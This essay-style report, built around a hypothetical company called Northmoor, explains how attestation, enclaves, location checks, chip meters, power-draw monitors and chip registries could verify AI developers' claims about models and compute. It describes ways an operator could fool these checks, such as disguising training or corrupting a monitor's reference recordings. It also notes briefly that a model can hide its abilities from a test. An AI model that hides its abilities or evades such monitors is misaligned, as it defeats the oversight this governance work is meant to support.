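Suppose a customer wants to know whether a Northmoor server is running the program that an auditor approved. Remote attestation would take four steps.

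1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. Nvidia fuses the secret key into its Blackwell chips during manufacturing, and no software can read it.
2. When the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements and the process a measured start-up. Say the approved program gives 5d20 and a version that secretly copies prompts gives e913.
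3. The customer sends a random number. The chip returns a report that contains the measurements and that number, signed with its secret key. Northmoor can't reuse last month's report, because it would contain the wrong number.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, checks that the maker issued the certificate, and compares the measurements with a list of expected values, which *EnclaveX* (2026) calls "golden" measurements. If it finds 5d20, it sends the prompt in encrypted form. If it finds e913, it stops.

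A server that runs a large model needs a report from its main processor as well as from its accelerators.

A measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To establish that, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same measurement. A server usually loads the model's weights after it has started, so the approved program must hash them separately as they arrive and have the chip include that hash in a signed report.

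### What the customer takes on trust

The maker could issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist, or its government could order it to. The maker usually also supplies the expected measurements and often runs the service that checks the reports. An attestation's strength therefore depends partly on the maker's systems and on how recent the list of expected measurements is, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

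Northmoor must also be unable to extract the secret key from a chip. With the key from just one chip, it could sign false reports on any computer, and each would pass the customer's check. Customers who compared their reports might still notice that one chip was supposedly answering more requests than any chip could handle.

The approved software may have a flaw that lets Northmoor's staff in. Its measurement would still be 5d20, because the program has not changed. When someone discovers such a flaw, the customer has to remove 5d20 from the list of acceptable values.

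Finally, the chip must resist anyone who opens the server and attacks it with laboratory equipment.

### Enclaves on AI accelerators

Attestation is most useful when combined with a secure enclave, because the customer needs to know that nobody can interfere with the program after the check. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including the operating system that Northmoor's staff control.

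Nvidia's H100 brought enclaves to AI accelerators. At first these enclaves did not work across several chips, which was a serious restriction because the largest models do not fit on one chip. The later B200 and B300 systems support enclaves across up to eight accelerators and encrypt the traffic between them.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, using a machine with eight B200s. With it on, serving a model with 229 billion weights was about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower.

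Almost all of the delay came from communication, because the machine has to encrypt each command it sends to an accelerator and the data that passes between accelerators. In one test program, the main processor sent about 181 commands for each step of the model's work, and protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Poorly configured software can therefore make enclaves seem much slower than they need to be.

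At 3% overhead, Northmoor could attest every answer, whereas proving one answer in 1,000 with FlashProve would add 7%. The attestation would also cover the whole answer, including the random choices that FlashProve does not check.

In March 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See* judged it impractical to run all of a large model's inference or fine-tuning inside enclaves. The B200 measurements seem to have made that judgment out of date for inference on a single machine, but they don't show that large training runs are practical. Northmoor's 20,000 accelerators would fill 2,500 such machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they assumed the enclaves were secure.

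### An audit with two sets of secrets

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer send its weights and an auditor send its test questions to an enclave, so that neither party sees the other's secrets.

The enclave starts from a published program and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. It attests to the program and the public key together, so both parties know that only this enclave can read what they encrypt with that key. Northmoor sends its weights, and the auditor sends the test questions and the code that scores the answers. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, without showing Northmoor the questions or the auditor the weights. It also publishes an attestation that links the result to the hashes of the weights, the questions and the code.

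Customers can use the same method later. Another enclave loads Northmoor's model, compares the model's hash with the one in the published audit, and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small model, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarizing and toxic answers. The prototype was very slow because its enclaves ran on ordinary processors instead of accelerators.

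| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, without enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Auditing 10 million tokens would take one of these enclaves about nine weeks and the GPU 14 hours. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the price, mainly because it required a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on accelerators might cost about five times as much as an ordinary GPU, but the later B200 figures suggest the extra cost could be far smaller.

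The model's weights were compressed to fit into the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on the general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. The protocol lets a developer serve the full model and use the enclave to show that the audited version is a compressed copy of it. Northmoor's customers should be careful with such evidence, because compression can change dangerous abilities as well as harmless ones. The auditor could test the full model on accelerators with enough memory.

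An enclave can show that the auditor's test gave a certain score, but not that the test was good. A model that hides its abilities from an ordinary test can hide them from the same test inside an enclave. The auditor also can't follow up on a strange answer if the enclave releases only the overall score, although the parties could agree to release more.

### When the owner is the suspect

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated enclave protections. How much this matters depends on who has the machines. A bank that rents servers from a cloud company wants to keep the company's staff out of its data. The cloud company has little reason to attack its own hardware to spy on one customer, and it would lose a lot of business if anyone found out.

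When a verifier checks Northmoor, the possible attacker is Northmoor itself. It owns the chips, keeps them in its own building for years, can hire specialists to study them, and would benefit directly from a false report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND study which found that the H100's security features were designed for shared clouds and do not protect the chip's operation against physical attack.

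Ansari argues that the protection need not be perfect, and distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws, which existing features such as signed firmware can largely deal with. Well-funded private groups could measure a chip's power use to work out its secrets, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. States could open chips and alter their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for them. Ansari worries more about a state inserting a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

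For checks between states, Ansari would therefore aim for hardware that reveals tampering, similar to the IAEA's approach. This works better for claims that can be faked only by altering many chips. Northmoor might have to do that to falsify the records of a large training run. If it altered 1% of its 50,000 chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would very probably pick at least one of them, as with false training records. But a key extracted from a single chip might be enough to deceive a customer about which model gave an answer, and the inspector would have only a 0.6% chance of picking that chip.

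For an audit, the two parties can put the enclave in a data center that neither controls, as Schnabl and colleagues did by using Amazon's. Both parties must then trust Amazon, which made the enclave technology and also runs the machines. They could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware, so that a false result would require several failures. However, each additional enclave is another place where the weights or the questions could leak.

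### Where is the chip?

A signed reply can also limit how far away a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If a trusted server sends a random number and receives the chip's signed reply after t seconds, the signal has had to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × t / 2.

Suppose Northmoor says that some of its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a trusted server in Singapore. The server sends one of these chips a message and receives the reply 6 milliseconds later. Because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.006 / 2 = 900 km from Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

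The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light travels about a third more slowly in ordinary optical fiber than in a vacuum, cables do not run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make the chip look farther away, so a fast reply is strong evidence that it is nearby. A slow reply is almost no evidence of where it is. If a busy network had delayed the reply to 40 milliseconds, the limit would have been 6,000 km, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. A verifier therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

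The delay shows where the signing key is. If someone has extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could use it to respond in the chip's place. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer in Shenzhen could rent one in Kuala Lumpur over the internet.

Nvidia has developed a location verification feature that uses the delay in communicating with its servers. The feature is about as accurate as other internet-based location services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It is part of software that data centers can use to monitor their chips' condition. Nvidia describes the software as opt-in and installed by the customer, so a company can use it to show where its chips are but can also keep them hidden by not installing it.

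### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips, mainly to stop advanced chips from reaching China illegally. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

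The bill does not necessarily require location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location check or a periodic inspection. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a company that knows the inspection date could move chips beforehand. This seems right, although the department could make its inspections unpredictable.

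On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, which includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The act was not yet law, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. The package would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which would address the case of the customer in Shenzhen.

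In the March version, the requirement applies to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. An American regulator would therefore learn nothing from it about what Northmoor does with chips in the United States.

### Chips that count and chips that stop

The chips described so far report on themselves. Researchers have also proposed chips that measure how much computation they do, or that work only with permission.

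The cheapest way to build a meter would be to use counters that accelerators already contain. According to Ansari, the H100 can count its operations and measure its memory use and traffic to other chips. But engineers included these counters to find faults, and software can access them, so a dishonest owner might be able to change the figures.

A design by the researcher James Petrie would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a circuit the chip needs and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its circuit until it receives a new license with a valid signature. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or less than 0.5%. Ansari suspects this estimate is too optimistic, because the blocks would also need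 defenses against the attacks on power and voltage described above.

Each of Northmoor's chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 2.4 × 10²⁰ a week. A regulator could issue each of the 20,000 chips in the declared run a weekly license for that amount and renew it 12 times, which would cover the 90 days. After that, the chips would stop unless Northmoor explained what it wanted to do next.

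Such a meter does not record what the operations are for. Northmoor would also need licenses for its other 30,000 chips, at least to serve customers, and it could use those chips to train a second model. The meters would still show whether the chips had been idle or had done up to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of unexplained work.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are meant to provide more detail. In this design, the accelerator sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, record hashes of the training data and enforce rules the parties have agreed on. The guarantee processor could also support negative claims, for example that a chip did no training in a certain week, by accounting for everything the chip did. If someone breaks into the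 enclosure, the system erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Ansari reports that the designers are confident some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator down. The slowdown could matter a great deal, since communication accounted for nearly all the overhead of the B200's much simpler protection.

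### What is ready

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. These are the ratings for mechanisms that depend on the chip itself.

| Mechanism | Rating | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
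| Attestation with commercial enclaves | Near-term | Owners with physical access |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | A network of trusted servers; possible spoofing |
| Enclaves that attest a whole training job | Research and development | Scaling to thousands of chips |
| Meters built into chips | Research and development | No working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Research and development | Physical security; unknown loss of speed |
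| Licenses and off-switches in hardware | Research and development | Years of chip design; political resistance |
| Limits on fast links between chips | Speculative | Training methods that need less communication |
| Training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative | No prototype; nobody has settled who holds the keys |

Ansari puts none of these in the top category, which is for mechanisms that can be deployed now. The mechanisms in that category, such as inspections, export controls and cloud companies' billing records, need no new function in the chip. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature.

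Some ratings may already be too cautious. Ansari rated enclaves lower partly because they could not cover several accelerators at once, which the B200 can do. But going from eight chips to 20,000 is still a large step, and better performance does not protect against an owner with laboratory equipment.

Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop meters and similar functions, plus another 4 years before enough chips had them. If work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and 2034. The delay matters because governments can now influence the few companies able to make the most advanced chips, but they will find it harder to impose a design if more countries learn to make such chips.

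### Objections to controlled chips

Critics fear that a chip with a control function has a back door. If a regulator can stop Northmoor's chips, a hacker who steals the regulator's signing key can stop them too, and a government might do so in a trade dispute. Supporters can reply that most verification doesn't require an off-switch. Nvidia says its monitoring software only reads data and cannot disable hardware remotely, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The FlexHEG designers also recommend basing the guarantee processor on open-source designs, which outsiders could search for hidden functions. The reply is convincing for attestation and location checks, but much less so for licenses, which work because someone can withhold them.

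Countries that import chips object that such controls would give the exporting country power over their economies. China's government has denounced the American bills, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One proposal would require several governments, or a majority of them, to approve any change to a chip's license. No detailed design exists, and an importing country might still doubt that only the agreed group can control the chip. The FlexHEG designers think fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

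Attestation also gives chipmakers a good deal of power. Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key and runs a service that checks the reports. It also sells chips to the companies that outsiders want to check. A verifier could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by checking signatures itself and keeping its own list of approved software, but it would still rely on Nvidia for the certificates.

Older chips will remain in use for years. If Northmoor replaced a quarter of its remaining older chips each year, about 16,000 of the 50,000 would be left after four years, nearly enough for another run like the declared one. Some checks can work with these chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training in which an enclave on the main processor holds the model and adds the random noise that differential privacy requires. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations, and the enclave repeats a random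 sample of their work to catch errors. Northmoor could use this to show that it had added the noise. But the method requires the company to cooperate, so it would not reveal older chips Northmoor was using in secret.

### What chips add to claims A and D

For claim A, that the model in use is the one that was tested, attestation is probably the most practical evidence for an ordinary customer. If the auditor publishes the hash of the tested weights, an enclave can show with each answer that it loaded the same weights, with an overhead of a few percent. The customer's software must reject any answer that arrives without a valid report, because Northmoor could otherwise send some requests to a cheaper model on an unprotected machine. The measured program should also include the filters and hidden instructions, since these affect what the customer sees.

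This evidence would show if an engineer had carelessly loaded the wrong version, and it would stop most employees from secretly switching models. A government that suspected Northmoor of attacking its own chips would also want to inspect the machines or recompute some of the answers.

For claim D, that the training run used the stated data and computation, a chip could sign training records as it produces them, which would make it much harder for staff to invent entries later. Northmoor could already do this for further training that fits on one eight-chip machine. If the 10% to 13% penalty also held across 2,500 machines, protecting the whole declared run would cost roughly $10 million, compared with $2.6 million for recomputing a sample. Unlike recomputation, this would let Northmoor keep its data and weights from the verifier, but nobody has yet shown that enclaves work at that scale.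 A hash of the data would show only which files went into training, so someone would still have to read them to check whether they matched Northmoor's description.

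## Can outsiders tell how computing power is being used?

A chip can sign records of its work only if its owner connects it to the scheme. An outsider trying to find out how Northmoor used the 2.7 million chip-days that its declared run left unexplained could ask the company for detailed accounts or measure the electricity its chips draw. Tracing chips from the factory onward might also reveal some that Northmoor never mentioned.

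### Why regulators count computation

Tens of thousands of accelerators are much harder to hide than an algorithm, which an engineer can carry out of a building on a small disk. The accelerators also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors can measure computing power, for example by examining operations per second, memory and the links between devices.

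A regulator can also apply a FLOP threshold before a model exists. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in earlier ones. Nobody can write a test for an ability they have not thought of, but a company can calculate the size of a training run in advance. For a time, a US executive order required companies to report models above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that California and New York now use.

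### Two ways to calculate a training run

The earlier calculation from Northmoor's training records assumed about six operations per weight (or parameter) for each token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, go toward predicting the next token. The other four go toward working out how to correct the weights. Therefore

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text, the total is

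6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An auditor can also start from the hardware. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, together they do 4 × 10¹⁹, and the run takes

(1.2 × 10²⁶) / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 35 days.

These calculations use different records, so an auditor can check one against the other. Suppose the electricity bills show that the chips were busy for 50 days, 15 more than the declared training explains. The company may have lost those 15 days to failed attempts, or used them for another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training that it did not declare.

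The auditor should not assume that the chips run at their advertised maximum speed, because chips rarely sustain it. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, the same honestly reported run would take 46 days.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

FLOP measure how much computation went into a model, but the link between computation and ability keeps shifting. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that better algorithms reduce the computation a dangerous ability requires, so a limit has to fall over time to keep covering models with that ability. If each year's improvements cut the requirement to a third, an equally capable version of the model above would need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two, both below a 10²⁶ threshold that the original crossed.

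The formula also covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model first writes answers, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them at six. If the same model wrote and trained on 20 trillion tokens, this stage would add

(2 + 6) × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is more than half as much as pre-training. A company can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which may improve the answers without any training at all.

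Thresholds are still an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely. But claim D means little unless Northmoor says which stages its 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP include.

### Publishing accounts of computing power

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and have outside auditors check the reports. Lifland wants companies to slow down AI development. A company that promises to spend less of its computing power on making models more capable would need a way to prove it had done so.

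Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such disclosures would work.

1. **Log.** The company records every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs it also records the code, the data and any further jobs that the first one started.
2. **Classify.** People and AI systems sort the jobs by purpose. The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
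3. **Publish.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of computing that went to each purpose, its methods, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company spends 66% of its computing power on making models more capable. If it agreed to slow down, that share might fall to 20%, and the share used to serve customers might rise to 51%.

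Classifying jobs takes judgment. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety, but they admit there are many edge cases.

The company would describe about 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research, so that readers could judge the classification for themselves. It would choose the projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. If a tenth of that computing power actually went to making models more capable, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such project, though someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

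Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures in documents where the law punishes false statements. They suggest starting with the framework that SB 53 requires and later moving to financial filings or a dedicated law with stronger penalties. They expect a chief executive who might be liable for a false figure would have staff check it more carefully.

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the visible computing power went where the company said (correctness) and that the company has no computing power outside the auditor's view (completeness). A rule that delays the internal use of new models depends on both checks, because a company could otherwise run the restricted model on unmonitored chips.

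### What a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under such pressure. This is a forecast, so the real error could be considerably larger.

Even 6% is a lot of computing power at a large company. If a company has a million of the chips described above, 6% of them is 60,000, and they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

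10²⁶ / (60,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 48 days.

An audit that met its target could therefore miss a training run big enough to cross the threshold in California and New York. At Northmoor, 6% is 3,000 chips, which would need more than two and a half years to reach that threshold. A percentage that works for a small developer may be useless for the largest ones, so an agreement would work better if it set the permitted error in chips or FLOP.

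The same audit would still verify a large shift in how a company uses its computing power. If a company said it had cut capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, an error of six percentage points would hardly affect the conclusion.

### Measuring the current into a chip

Northmoor's logs come from its own software, so its staff could edit them. To get evidence they cannot edit, a verifier could clamp a sensor around a chip's power cable and record how the current changes as the chip works.

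Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200. The chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including idling. A program trained on such recordings could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip draws less power while updating the weights than during the steps before and after.

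The researchers also recorded training that they had disguised as inference. After learning from other disguises, the program detected three of the four types at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a second test raised that to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by between 28% and 69%.

This approach requires examples of forbidden work, and a program that learned from one set of recordings may fail on another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published programs on new recordings. One classified all of the chip's permitted prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

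Kimpson therefore tested the opposite approach, a program that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

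On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, in the declared inference. The program detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the program was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

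### When the reference is wrong

The program's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted work, which the verifier makes on Northmoor's own chips. If the verifier leaves out a permitted kind of work altogether, the program raises alarms whenever the chip does it. When Kimpson left out idling, the program raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This makes the program useless, but the verifier at least knows that something is wrong.

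A corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the chip is secretly training a model while the verifier records, the program can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on permitted work, so the verifier sees the same results as if the company were obeying the rules.

Verifiers can test for this by running their own training and checking that the monitor flags it. In one test, a working monitor flagged all of the training and a broken one flagged 0.17%. The check can miss problems, because some corrupted monitors still caught obvious training but missed hidden training. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the original recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with training that resembles the kind it is meant to find.

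The experiment was also very small, using a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than the 400 billion in the example above. Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adjusts the disguise in response, though a government verifying a treaty would have to expect one.

### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable. If a data center had 100,000 chips, each with its own sensor and the same alarm rate, inspectors would receive

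100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

A single alarm is very little evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly produce anything from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour. The alarm also happened while the chip was idle, whereas most chips in a commercial data center would be running declared inference. Kimpson's test day included less than half an hour of declared inference. It produced no alarms, but that is compatible with as many as six an hour on each chip.

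To get only ten false alarms a day, the verifier would need a rate about 27,000 times lower than the one Kimpson measured. Better sensors might help, but the verifier could also ignore isolated alarms. At 11,000 false alarms an hour, about three start every second, so if each lasts ten seconds, around 30 chips are in alarm at any moment. A training run on 1,000 chips would keep all 1,000 in alarm for days, which inspectors would easily notice.

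This assumes that false alarms are independent, but a software update could change the current into every chip at once and set off 100,000 alarms in a minute. The verifier would then have to make new reference recordings, under supervision, before the monitor was useful again.

### One meter for a whole building

A verifier could instead measure the entire data center's electricity use. When thousands of chips train one model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. This makes the building's power use rise and fall regularly. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

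*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so one building would produce about three false alarms a day.

The most effective disguise tested hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%, so a run that would normally take 35 days would take between 67 and 127 on the same chips. A longer run gives the verifier more days to check, but a disguise that escapes detection one day may well escape it the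 next.

All of this data came from a mathematical model of a data center, in which the training run accounted for about 90% of the peak power of the building's AI work. A run on 6% of the chips, which an audit of the company's accounts might miss, would probably be much harder to detect. Other machines with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm.

### What electricity use cannot rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might hope to work out the amount of computation from the electricity bill. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies, for example with the chip's voltage and the type of numbers it is multiplying. If an honest run could have used more energy than this one did, the difference may have paid for hidden work:

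hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of the declared work + uncertainty about overheads such as cooling) / (lowest energy per hidden operation).

Suppose Northmoor's 6 × 10²⁵ declared operations could have taken anywhere from 1.5 to 1.8 trillionths of a joule each. If hidden operations also need at least 1.5, the meter cannot rule out

(0.3 / 1.5) × 6 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ hidden operations,

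even if the overheads are known exactly.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the uncertainty in inferring computation from power draw on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind the company declared. This is a cautious theoretical limit, but the researchers showed that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity in practice.

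The limit fell to 0.059 when they assumed the verifier could also repeat the declared work and impose further restrictions. If each of the 20,000 chips in Northmoor's declared run had a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, their capacity over 90 days would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The meter alone would leave room for 1.8 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, three times the declared run. With all the restrictions, that would fall to about 9 × 10²⁴, or 15% of the declared run.

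These limits assume that the declared work took place. A power meter cannot confirm this, so the verifier needs other evidence, such as recomputation of the training records.

### Inference only, or training within limits?

If governments agreed to restrict large training runs but let companies keep serving customers, they could forbid all training in certain data centers or allow training up to a limit.

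A ban on training is easier to check. The weights should never change, so a verifier can compare their hash from week to week and rerun a sample of queries to see whether the answers match. The verifier can also make training impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. The chips could still answer users, but the wipes would erase any new weights before the company could save them. The essay says that this measure alone would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it.

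Verifying a limit on training requires much more information. A run that has used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP looks the same from outside as one that has used 1.1 × 10²⁶. The verifier has to know where each run started, which jobs belonged to it and how much computation they used in total, and the company will consider much of this secret. Kimpson's monitor would also work poorly, because recordings of the permitted training would have to go into the reference, and the program might then accept other training too.

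But a company can still make progress on AI development in a data center that runs only inference. Models there can generate text that the company later uses to train another model elsewhere, and AI agents can carry out research. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore predicts that rival states would need to verify more than a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference.

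Northmoor could reserve 30,000 of its chips for inference and do all its training on the other 20,000, which inspectors would examine much more closely. If it secretly switched the 30,000 to training, those chips would need about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A monitor that took two weeks to raise a convincing alarm would catch the run when it was about 15% complete.

None of these methods is ready to support a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off far more easily than they can tell what a running chip is doing. Better tools for checking running chips would allow the data centers to reopen.

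### Chips that nobody declared

Sensors and audits work only in buildings that the verifier knows about. A commenter on a LessWrong draft called *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objected that its scheme would fail if a government and its companies could build data centers in secret. The reply conceded that this was a very important problem but treated it as outside the draft's scope.

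In their July 2026 taxonomy, Koopmanschap and Barten found the same gap in the wider literature. They examined eight proposals for international agreements and sorted the measures into three groups: monitoring known chips, keeping new chips from disappearing, and searching for hidden ones. The proposals focused most on chips that verifiers already know about.

A chip registry is one way to keep track of new chips, and seven of the eight proposals include one. It would record each chip from the factory to the data center, and inspectors could visit to confirm that the chips were still there. The registry would also allow a simple calculation:

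missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips at registered sites.

The result depends on accurate production figures. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If factory records were wrong by 1%, about 200,000 chips could be missing without anyone knowing, and together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks.

Smugglers need fewer chips as algorithms improve, so a theft during transport that seems unimportant now could matter in a few years. Export rules such as those in the Chip Security Act are meant to address this problem, but they do not cover chips that companies buy legally and then fail to register.

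Claim E also covers computers that Northmoor rents. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills for that use. If every cloud company reported these figures to a regulator, the regulator could add up all of Northmoor's rentals, which no single cloud company can do. The reports would have to identify the real customer, but only two of the eight proposals would make cloud companies check who their customers are.

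To trace existing chips, investigators can search public documents, sales records and satellite images. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the chips in those last two ownership groups, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, though nobody has shown that one exists.

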